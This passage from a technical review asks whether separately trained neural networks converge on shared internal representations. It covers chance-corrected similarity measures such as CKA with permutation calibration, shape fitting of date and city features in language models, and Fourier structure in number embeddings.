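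The scores were low, with the highest at about 0.16. Identical models would score 1, and a pair of unrelated layers about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They had also tried CKA, which showed only a "very weak trend". They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it also depends on how similarly a model represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

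Comparing an image model with a language model is a harder test of convergence than comparing two language models, because the two receive different kinds of input. If the overall geometry of such pairs were converging, it would be more plausible that separately trained language models share small features such as the weekday circle.

### Why unrelated models can get high scores

Suppose two unrelated models each have *d* dimensions, filled with independent random numbers of variance 1 for *n* inputs. With a limited number of inputs, every pair of dimensions across the two models has some small covariance by chance. The squared covariance averages 1/(*n* − 1), and there are *d*² pairs, so the squares add up to about *d*²/(*n* − 1). Gröger and colleagues prove this result, including for models of different widths. Linear CKA adds up these squares, so the chance covariances don't cancel. It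 then divides by the sizes of the two models' own covariance matrices, which gives a chance score of roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for models with 768 dimensions and 0.80 for models with 4,096.

Real activations have most of their variance in relatively few directions, which lowers the chance score, but the score still depends on width. When Gröger and colleagues compared image models from the same family on the same 1,024 images, the correction for chance similarity grew with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88). Width also inflates the scores of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues construct a case where the true CKA can be 0.25, but the measured score approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

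Procrustes similarity has the same problem. mKNN is much less affected because its chance score depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on width. RSA's chance score stays near zero because accidental correlations are as likely to be negative as positive.

Reporting only the highest-scoring pair of layers adds a second error. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both errors raise their scores, and measured similarity can rise with capability even if the models are not becoming more alike.

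### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by measuring it directly. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score *s* with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that each input in the first model is paired with a random input in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this *K* times.
3. Sort all *K* + 1 scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(*K* + 1), rounded up, where α is usually 0.05.
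4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

*s*_cal = max( (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

Shuffling breaks the pairing between the two models' points but leaves each model's cloud of points unchanged. Any similarity that remains must come from the width, the number of inputs or the general shape of the clouds. Calibrating against this chance similarity can reverse the order of two results. A wide pair of models with a score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80 gets a calibrated score of 0.25, while a narrow pair with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.38.

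The same shuffles also give a *p*-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the models were unrelated:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as *s*) / (*K* + 1).

When a study reports the best score among many layer pairs, it must select the best score from the shuffled data in the same way. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers of the second model, find the best layer pair again, and set the threshold from these best scores. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then choosing the best is not enough, since the resulting scores still rose with depth in their simulations of unrelated models.

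*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses a simpler version. It uses translated sentences to compare language models trained on separate languages, and shuffles the sentences once for each of 36 language pairs. A single shuffle gives a rough estimate of the chance score but doesn't show how much that score varies, so it can't provide a threshold.

### What remained after calibration

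Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on the same 1,024 image-caption pairs, using 12 language models and 17 image models (204 model pairs). For each similarity measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability rank.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
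| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, ten neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs, because shuffling is expensive for that measure.

Calibration weakened the trend, but all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN, most with *p* near 0.002, the lowest value that 500 shuffles allow. So each image model has something in common with each language model, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry becomes more alike as language models improve. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

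Even the neighbours that two models share may reflect only fairly coarse similarity. With 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest one percent. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million items, and the ten-neighbour score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, but in a large one it can be a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The score stayed stable when the researchers instead counted the nearest one percent at every pool size.

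They also found that the original trend no longer holds for recent language models, whose representations have stopped getting closer to those of the image models as performance on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks improves.

Pairs of models with the same kind of input scored much higher, staying between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. Koepke and colleagues also tested six language models from different families on detailed captions of images from a single category, such as one kind of animal. RSA between the models was 0.94 to 0.98, so they ranked even these fine differences in nearly the same order. This result is more relevant than the image-text results to whether language models share features, although some of the agreement may come from captions using the same words.

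### Do models agree on distances or only on neighbours?

mKNN differs from CKA in two ways. It looks only at nearby inputs, and it ignores how far apart they are. The Aristotelian hypothesis attributes the surviving trend to the first difference, but You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the second matters more. They built a measure that spans the whole set of inputs while still ignoring distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which connects all *n* inputs with *n* − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. To build one, add links from shortest to longest and skip any that would join two inputs already connected. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

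After calibration, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance. The overlap generally grew with capability and had a correlation of 0.97 with mKNN. You et al. conclude that models share global structure as well as local neighbourhoods.

However, the tree is partly a local measure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so some of the correlation with mKNN follows from how the tree is constructed. A tree also can't contain a loop. For seven days arranged in a ring, it is a chain of six links that leaves out the widest gap, so a ring and a straight row can have identical trees. Agreement on this measure would therefore not show that two models both have a weekday circle.

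To test distances, You and colleagues kept the same shared neighbours and links but gave each a weight:

*w* = exp( −|log *D*_X − log *D*_Y| / *t* ).

Here *D*_X and *D*_Y are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and *t* is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.01.

| Tolerance *t* | Share of mKNN score kept | Share of tree score kept |
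|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance lowers every weight, so the scores had to fall. The first two rows are roughly what we would see if the models' distances typically differed by 10 to 17 percent, a moderate mismatch. The stronger evidence is that the scores' rise with capability also flattened as the tolerance shrank, for neighbours and trees. In terms of the four kinds of agreement, better models converge more clearly in arrangement than in distances, at least when one of them is an image model.

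### Directions between inputs

A result by Shang and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. Using the whitened and rotated models described earlier, they measured how closely the direction from one input to another matches between two models. On photographs and their captions, the average cosine was 0.73 between language models, 0.45 between image models and 0.31 between a language model and an image model (averages for whole concepts were higher). Untrained networks scored close to zero. They tested each rotation on new inputs, so chance matches don't inflate these scores as they do CKA.

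The new measure, agreement in direction, is close to a whitened Procrustes similarity tested on new inputs. Once we subtract each model's mean, summing the dot products of matching directions over all pairs of inputs gives the same total, up to a constant, as summing those of matching positions. Whitening removes many of the differences in distance that ordinary Procrustes penalises, so two models' directions can match even when the distances in their original activations differ.

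Agreement on directions also increased with model size. Shang and colleagues didn't compute CKA or mKNN for the same models, so it is unclear how much this trend conflicts with the calibrated results. Their measure is also sensitive to further training. After ten passes of fine-tuning on labelled photographs, the directions in an image model's deep layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with those in the original model.

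### How similar are two runs of one recipe?

Scores between models from different developers are easier to interpret alongside scores between runs that differ only in their seed. In a study from November 2026, Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five on each of five text collections. Parra then gave them all the same English sentences and computed linear CKA between seeds. These are the averages over the last eight of the twelve layers:

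| Training text | CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| Simple English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code written as text | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (untrained) | 0.67 |

The CKA we should expect between two runs of the same recipe depends on the recipe. A CKA of 0.7 between models from different developers would be low if two runs of each recipe score 0.9, but about as high as we could hope for if they score 0.7. The code models are also being compared on English text, which most of them hardly saw in training, so their scores might differ on code. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that the number of training tasks matters too: small models trained on a single task could differ noticeably between seeds, while models trained on two tasks had a CKA of at least 0.89 between seeds.

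The untrained networks' score of 0.67 comes from just one pair, but it suggests that a shuffled baseline can miss similarity that doesn't come from learning. Two untrained networks that read the same sentences can give similar activations to sentences with similar words. This similarity depends on matching each sentence to itself across the two networks, so correcting for a shuffled baseline need not remove it. An untrained baseline shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture, whereas a shuffled baseline shows only how much is accidental.

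Training can even lower the similarity score. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 between untrained versions of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, but only 0.013 to 0.015 between the middle layers of the trained versions. The result comes from one pair of models with quite different architectures, so it may be an extreme case.

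High agreement between seeds can also come from very few directions. Parra used the participation ratio to estimate how many directions carry substantial variance. The ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. It equals the number of dimensions if they all have the same variance, and approaches 1 if one dominates. The models trained on machine code had about three effective dimensions, while those trained on stories reached about 26. Two models with three effective dimensions can reach a CKA of 0.86 by agreeing on little more than those three.

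### Calibrating a circle of seven days

Permutation calibration also works for a single feature, but seven days limit how small *p* can be. Suppose we isolate the weekday plane in two models and find seven evenly spaced days in calendar order in both. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven names to the second model's points. Fourteen of these, the seven rotations of the correct assignment and their mirror images, leave the circle unchanged and give the same perfect score. Even if we try every assignment, *p* can't be lower than 14/5,040, or about 0.003.

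Random shuffling can hide this limit. A test with 500 random shuffles has about a one in four chance of missing all 14 equivalent assignments and giving a *p* of 0.002. Trying all 5,040 assignments is better and takes almost no time. The twelve months don't have this problem in practice, because only 24 of their 479 million assignments are equivalent.

The limit matters when researchers test many features at once. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 19 or more tests, even two perfect weekday circles would miss the corrected threshold. Raw scores don't help much either, because CKA averages one third over all 5,040 assignments. If the second model had two neighbouring days swapped, CKA would still be 0.81, but *p* would be at least 0.022.

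Real circles are uneven, so the 14 assignments get slightly different scores and *p* can be lower. If the correct assignment and its rotations and reflections all score better than the other 5,026, the models agree on the order of the days. There is evidence that the uneven gaps match only if the correct assignment also scores better than its 13 rotations and reflections.

The result also depends on what we shuffle. A dataset might contain thousands of sentences, each naming a day. If we shuffle individual sentences, two models will score far above chance as long as both distinguish the days, even if neither arranges them in a circle. Such a score shows that the models share information about the days. To test whether they also arrange the days the same way, we have to keep all the sentences about one day together and shuffle the names of the days. Gröger and colleagues give the general rule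 that grouped inputs need shuffles that preserve the groups.

### From whole layers to single features

A high whole-layer score doesn't guarantee that two models share a small feature, as the weekday circle example showed. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which compares all 435 pairs of 30 seeds, also notes that CKA doesn't identify which features the models share.

Koepke and colleagues show that a few directions can determine a score. In their comparison of image and language models, three directions carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only those three and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models with the same kind of input agreed on the smaller directions, so these were not just noise. The near-perfect RSA between language models on fine differences is therefore some indirect evidence that they share small features too. It is indirect because none of those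 captions were chosen to vary the day of the week.

The weaker trend after calibration concerns whether image and language models become more alike as language models improve. Two language models could share a weekday circle at every level of capability, so the trend is not evidence against one. The method would also probably miss a shared circle, because both Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues averaged a language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption. In a caption of 20 tokens, the word "Tuesday" contributes one twentieth of that average, and most captions don't name a day.

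## Do different language models form the same circles, lines and clusters?

Varying one concept at a time in the prompts and reading the activation at a chosen token is a better test than averaging over whole captions. Two studies do this for several families of language models. One looks for circles, lines and clusters in each model separately. The other directly compares the arrangement of hundreds of words between models, but doesn't look for any particular shape.

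### Fitting a shape chosen in advance

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for testing which of several shapes best describes a feature. Suppose each prompt gives the dates on which three people took a bus and asks who went first. The label *y* of the prompt is the date of the correct answer, scaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) then has four steps:

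1. Choose a shape and compute how far apart any two labels would be on it. On a circle of radius 1, the distance is *d*ᵢⱼ = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|. Dates half a year apart are at distance 2, and New Year's Eve nearly coincides with New Year's Day.
2. Find points in a few dimensions (three in this study) whose distances match these ideal distances as closely as possible.
3. Fit a linear map *W* by regression, so that it takes each activation *x* as close as possible to its ideal point.
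4. Apply *W* to activations that played no part in the fit, and compute the stress:

*S* = Σ ( ‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ )² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ².

A perfect fit has a stress *S* of 0. The study reports −log *S*, so a higher score means a better fit. At a score of 2.5, *S* is 0.08 and the distances are off by about 29 percent of their typical size.

The group repeated this for seven shapes: a straight line, a half-circle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a "discrete circle" that counts steps around the ring, and clusters that are all equally far apart. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B in both base and instruction-tuned versions (the latter are further trained to follow requests). They also tested instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the results for seven tasks, and its last column shows how close the competing shapes were in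 one model.

| What the question is about | Usual best shape | Exceptions among the eight models | Best score and runner-up, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Circle | Llama-3.2-3B base: discrete circle | 2.27; discrete circle 2.21 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | None | 6.85; half-circle 6.55 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | None | 2.94; logarithmic half-circle 2.35 |
| Year of a historical event | Half-circle | Llama-3.2-3B base: discrete circle; Gemma base: logarithmic line | 1.99; logarithmic half-circle 1.92 |
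| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | None | 3.57; logarithmic half-circle 2.02 |
| Time of day | Circle | Gemma instruction-tuned: half-circle | 1.21; discrete circle 1.14 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | None | 6.98; circle 6.94 |

In an eighth task, the only question was whether a month was warm or cold. Two groups of points fit a line, a half-circle and a pair of clusters equally well. Six of the seven shapes got identical scores, so this task can't distinguish between those six.

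Across the other seven tasks, the best shape was the usual one in 52 of 56 cases. The three sizes of instruction-tuned Llama agreed on every task. Both exceptions for historical events come from base models that answered only 1 percent of those questions correctly. The analysis uses correctly answered prompts, so there may have been very few to fit.

The eight models are not independent tests, however, because four are Llamas and each base model shares its original training with its instruction-tuned version. The comparison between developers therefore covers three model families.

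### How much of the shape comes from the method?

SMDS uses the labels to search for the shape, so it could find one that has little to do with how the model arranges the concept. To check for this, Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits with shuffled labels in three instruction-tuned models. For dates, the score fell from 1.93 to 1.00 in Llama, from 2.93 to 0.86 in Qwen and from 2.37 to 0.81 in Gemma. The method therefore doesn't produce a good circle when the activations carry no information about the labels.

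Time of day did much worse. Shuffling the labels lowered the score by only 0.22 in Llama and 0.07 in Qwen, so the agreement on a circle in that row of the table is weak evidence. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear ring at the token where the time appears, but not at the end of the prompt. These prompts also state the current time in the same format, and the two times may interfere with each other.

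Scores are also hard to compare across shapes, because the shuffled scores were higher for circles. They ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for circles, 0.48 to 0.74 for half-circles and 0.24 to 0.52 for logarithmic lines. This is partly because distances on a circle vary less around their average, so poor guesses are penalized less. Guessing the average distance for every pair would score about 1.66 on an evenly filled circle and 1.27 on an evenly filled half-circle.

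For dates, the circle beat the half-circle by only 0.07 to 0.23 in the seven models for which the study lists every score. This is about the size of the advantage, so the scores alone can't distinguish a ring from an arch. The month plots of Engels and colleagues, who grouped dictionary elements without using the order of the months, are better evidence for a ring.

The choice of shapes matters too. In three dimensions, at most four clusters can all be equally far apart, so the cluster template can fit four seasons but not twelve equally separated months. Its score for dates was only about 0.5. If a model stored the months as twelve unordered categories, SMDS could still project them onto a circle, and the cluster template couldn't score highest. Shuffling individual dates doesn't rule this out. As with sentences about weekdays, a stricter control would keep each month's prompts together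 and shuffle only the order of the months.

In the season task, the linear map was flexible enough to fit six of the seven shapes almost perfectly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a stress of 0.002 or less. Four clusters fitted best, but a straight line did nearly as well, so the result shows little more than that the seasons are easy to separate.

Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that different shapes often have similar scores. In their first significance tests, the winning shape was usually not significantly better than those in second to fourth place. They then resampled the data 500 times, which gave a clear winner for every task except the one about warm and cold months. But with enough resamples, even a tiny consistent gap becomes significant, so the ranking is stable for these prompts but the gap may still be too small to matter.

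The logarithmic lines for duration and frequency are the most convincing results. They outscored the other shapes by wide margins in all the models, even though that shape had low shuffled scores. But the labels were spaced roughly logarithmically, from one day to several years, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that the logarithmic compression may be an artefact of their dataset.

### Do models place cities on a sphere?

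The group also applied SMDS to geography. In each prompt, they stated where three people live and asked who lives closest to one of them. The labels were the latitude and longitude of that person's city, and the candidate shapes were a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and a shape based on distances along the Earth's surface.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Flat map | Cylinder | Surface distances | Sphere |
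|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.93 | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.77 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.95 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.25 |

The sphere scored highest in all three models, and the flat map scored lowest. This may reflect the sphere's built-in advantage, which is even larger than the circle's, rather than the models having learned that the Earth is round. For points spread evenly over the whole shape, guessing the average distance for every pair would score about 2.2 on a sphere and 1.5 on a flat map twice as wide as it is high, a gap of about 0.7. The sphere's actual lead over the flat map was less than 0.4. The 2.2 and 1.5 are rough estimates because real cities are not evenly spread.

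The continents appeared in roughly the right relative positions in Gemma's projection. The results are good evidence that all three models encode information about where cities are, but much weaker evidence that they all arrange the cities on a sphere.

### When the same template implies the same shape

Tiblias and colleagues compared each model with an ideal shape, not with other models. Two models can both be closest to a circle but deviate from it in different ways, especially when typical errors are near 29 percent. Their result is evidence of a similar arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the distances match across models.

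A template gives stronger evidence when every model matches it exactly. The weekday rings that Gupta and colleagues found in three models all follow calendar order, so the order must be the same in all three, even without a direct comparison.

The same study found that the models differ in the regions between the days. Gupta and colleagues moved an activation a small step along the ring in an early layer and measured how much a late layer changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a step between two days had 3.7 times the effect of a step at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The first two models seem to represent the days as separate states with sharp boundaries between them. The boundaries are much weaker in GPT-2 XL, although its days are in the same order.

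### Comparing words directly between models

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares models with each other instead of with a template. It covers 23 base models from six families (Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia), with 0.4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

They treat a concept as a cloud of points. A word such as "belief" has a slightly different activation in every sentence, and these activations form its cloud. For 40 words, including "belief" and "carpet", they collected 100 excerpts from Wikipedia to test whether two models arrange the points of the same cloud in the same way. They also put about 300 words into identical sentences to test whether two models arrange the words in the same way relative to each other.

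Both tests used a version of CKA that leaves out each input's similarity to itself and corrects for the limited number of inputs. The group also checked for chance similarity using permutation calibration with 200 shuffles. CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model, but dropped a little near the final layers. Parra's GPT-2 copies, trained on the same text from different seeds, had a CKA of 0.69 to 0.90 with each other. The inputs and the version of CKA differ, but the similarity between different developers' models seems surprisingly close to the similarity between copies of one model.

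Some of this similarity could arise because both models read the same words. To test this, Hu and colleagues scrambled the order of the words in their prompts, which destroyed the meaning of the sentences. Agreement between models was much lower on the scrambled prompts, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Agreement with the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe was also lower. The models therefore share more than a response to individual words, though this doesn't mean that they share any particular circle or curve.

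### How context moves a concept

Hu and colleagues mainly studied how a word's activation changes with its context. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*," and into five other sentences, such as one about the feelings the word evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the other five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one.

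Context displaces different words by very different vectors, so there is structure to compare across models. In four models from different families, the largest principal component accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance in displacement directions. In all four, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41).

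To see which models agree most, the group compared each model's displacements with those in Qwen2.5-32B, which scored highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They had no MMLU scores for Pythia and left it out, so the correlations cover 16 models.

| Agreement with Qwen2.5-32B, measured by | Correlation with MMLU score | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.78 | 0.31 |
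| Grassmann distance (margin over chance) | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Agreement on displacements correlates more strongly with capability than with size when we measure agreement with CKA. The difference is much smaller for the Grassmann distance, and with 16 models it could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether capability itself is responsible. Five of the 16 models belong to the same family as the reference model. Three others, the Ministral models, are also related to each other, since Mistral made all of them by pruning a 24-billion-parameter model and training the smaller versions to imitate it. The three models from 2023 are all among the five with the lowest MMLU scores. Newer models may agree more with Qwen2.5-32B because their training data are more like its training data. Hu and colleagues note that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data.

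### Predicting one model's displacements from another's

A stricter test is to use one model to predict what happens in another. Hu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B as targets. They held back a fifth of the words. To predict how a held-back word *w* moves in the target, they averaged the displacements φⱼ of the other words in the target, weighted by how similarly those words move to *w* in the source:

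predicted φ(*w*) = Σ *s*ⱼφⱼ / Σ |*s*ⱼ|.

Here *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of words *j* and *w* in Qwen2.5-7B. If "hope" moves much like "wish" and "belief" in Qwen, the method predicts that it will also move like those two words in Llama, whichever direction they move there. The method needs no rotation between the models because Qwen is used only to compute the weights.

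One score measured whether the words predicted to move furthest did so, and the other measured whether each word's direction differed from the average direction as predicted. Both scores were positive for all three targets at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models. Both were close to zero when the weights were shuffled or when random vectors replaced the predictions.

This directly shows that models share relations between displacements, but the baselines are rather easy to beat. Shuffling the weights removes all information about which words are similar, so we can't tell how much of the success requires a second language model. If similar words tend to move in similar ways, weights from Word2Vec might also predict decently. Testing the target's own similarities would also help, since it would show how much of the predictable structure carries over between models.

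Weekdays may be an especially simple case. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web page excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the seven days in turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the context mostly moved all seven days together and left the ring's orientation intact. Subtracting the average of the seven days in each context reduced the scatter of each day's points from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius. Two models could therefore share a weekday ring even if the same sentence moves it in unrelated ways in each. A comparison between models should subtract this average for each sentence, because differences in context may otherwise look like differences in shape.

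### Direct comparisons of a single shape are scarce

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the weekday ring in two independently trained language models, using a measure such as RSA or Procrustes distance. Direct tests of other single features are also scarce, except for numbers. Theory provides some indirect evidence. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive shapes for months, years and cities from patterns in text and find that large language models match them, but this again compares each model with a prediction, not with another model.

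The closest direct test is in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, which trains small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never see ordinary language, and each city appears only as a code number, so they have to work out the map from the answers. The comparison uses one activation per city, so CKA measures the agreement between whole maps and avoids the problem of a small feature in a large layer.

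Models that were each trained on a single task formed very different shapes depending on the task. Training on questions about distance produced thread-like structures, angles produced a two-dimensional sheet, and compass directions produced separate fragments. Despite these differences, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the models.

Training on more tasks made the maps more alike, even between models that had no task in common. In the later layers, the average CKA between such models levelled off at about 0.85 when each was trained on two or three tasks. A model trained on all seven tasks showed a recognisable world map in its largest principal components. These results are good evidence that separately trained networks can converge on the same multidimensional feature. However, all the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same coordinates,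 so it is unclear how far the results extend to language models from different developers.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) directly compares a base language model with its post-trained version (the same model after further training). For each of eight features, including how surprising the previous token was, it averages the activations at each value and compares the two models' resulting sets of points. On text that the post-trained model had written, the points for matching values lay in opposing directions on average, with negative cosines for all eight features. CKA was still high for six of them, so most of the shapes were preserved despite a large change of direction. But the two versions share their original training, so the result doesn't show whether separate training runs would produce the same shapes.

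## Do different architectures and training runs learn the same representation of numbers?

Numbers make a better test than weekdays. Llama 3's tokenizer has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so researchers can compare a thousand labelled points instead of seven. Numbers also have many properties to look for, such as whether they are even or what their last digit is.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying the architecture, optimizer, training text and tokenizer one at a time. Most of their measurements use token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. An embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence, so each number has exactly one vector.

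### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Suppose the embeddings of 7, 17, 27 and 37 have something in common, and so do those of 8, 18, 28 and 38. Some part of the embedding then repeats every ten numbers. The Fourier transform finds such patterns by comparing the embeddings with waves of different periods. For a wave of period *T*, multiply each embedding *e*(*n*) by the height of the wave at *n* and add up the results over all *N* numbers. If part of the embedding rises and falls with the wave, the products build up. If not, they mostly cancel. Using both a cosine and a sine wave catches the pattern wherever it starts:

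power(*T*) = ( ‖Σ *e*(*n*) cos(2π*n*/*T*)‖² + ‖Σ *e*(*n*) sin(2π*n*/*T*)‖² ) / *N*.

In language models, the Fourier power of number embeddings has sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) was an early report of periodic patterns in the number embeddings of several pretrained models. Fu and colleagues found peaks at the same three periods in every system they examined, including Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM (which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward), and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText.

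Fu and colleagues found peaks at the same periods without using a model, by applying the Fourier transform to counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. This is probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than nearby numbers. A model could therefore acquire the peaks just by learning which numbers are common, so finding them in two models is weak evidence that both represent the last digit.

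### A strong peak can hide overlapping classes

A stricter test is whether a linear classifier can read the remainder of *n* after division by *T* from the embedding. For *T* = 10, the remainder is the last digit. To relate this test to the peaks, Fu and colleagues sort the numbers into *T* classes by remainder and take the average embedding of each class. Let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T*, …, (*T* − 1)/*T*, which together describe any pattern that repeats every *T* numbers. They show that Φ/*N* equals the average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

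- If Φ = 0, a linear classifier can't identify the remainder better than chance.
- For any *T*, any required power *C* and any margin ε, however small, there are embeddings with Φ > *C* for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/*T* + ε.

The first part holds because all the class averages coincide when Φ is zero, so logistic regression, the study's classifier, does best by ignoring the embedding. The second part holds because Φ depends only on the averages, not on how widely each class is scattered around its average.

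The proof uses embeddings with a single dimension:

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (remainder of *n*) + *B* × (number of complete blocks of *T* below *n*).

For the numbers 0 to 9 with *T* = 2 and *A* = 1, setting *B* = 0.1 places the even numbers between 0 and 0.4 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.4, so one cut-off separates them perfectly. If *B* = 1.5, the ten values are 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6 and 7, which alternate between even and odd. The best cut-off then gets only six of the ten right, and with a thousand numbers it would get 501 right. The two class averages are 1 apart for both values of *B*, so Φ is the same.

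In the alternating case, the power at period 2 is less than twice that at neighbouring periods, so the peak is small. Random scatter gives a clearer example. Suppose the even numbers are centred on 0 and the odd ones on 1, but each number differs from its centre by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. With a thousand numbers, the power at period 2 is on average 11 times that at other periods, yet the best cut-off separates odd from even correctly only about 54 percent of the time. The Fourier transform averages out the scatter by pooling all thousand numbers, while a classifier labels each number from its own value alone.

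### Does the architecture matter?

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured how well a linear classifier could read remainders for numbers left out of its own training, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*).

Whatever the value of *T*, a κ of 0 percent means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 100 percent means that it is always right. For the last digit, a κ of 85 percent means that the classifier is right about 87 percent of the time.

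They compared a Transformer with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recurrent networks with a linear memory update. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network with a non-linear update. Muon and AdamW are two algorithms for adjusting a network's weights during training.

| Model | κ for the last digit, Muon | κ for the last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
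| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM | not tested | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | not tested | 39 |

All of them have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its last digits are unreadable because the scatter within each class obscures the differences between classes. In the best single direction, its ratio of between-class to within-class variance is about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's. The LSTM's Fourier spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number counts, so its embeddings may reflect little more than how common each number is.

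Both linear recurrent networks do well, so recurrence itself doesn't seem to explain the LSTM's poor result. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even. The LSTM and the Transformer aren't perfectly matched, because the LSTM has 101 million parameters outside its embeddings and the Transformer has 189 million. Still, the improvement from residual connections shows that a small design change can determine whether a visible pattern is usable.

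The optimizer matters about as much as the choice among the three successful architectures. The Transformer scores highest with Muon, but switching to AdamW lowers its score by 13 points and raises Mamba-2's by 3, which puts Mamba-2 first.

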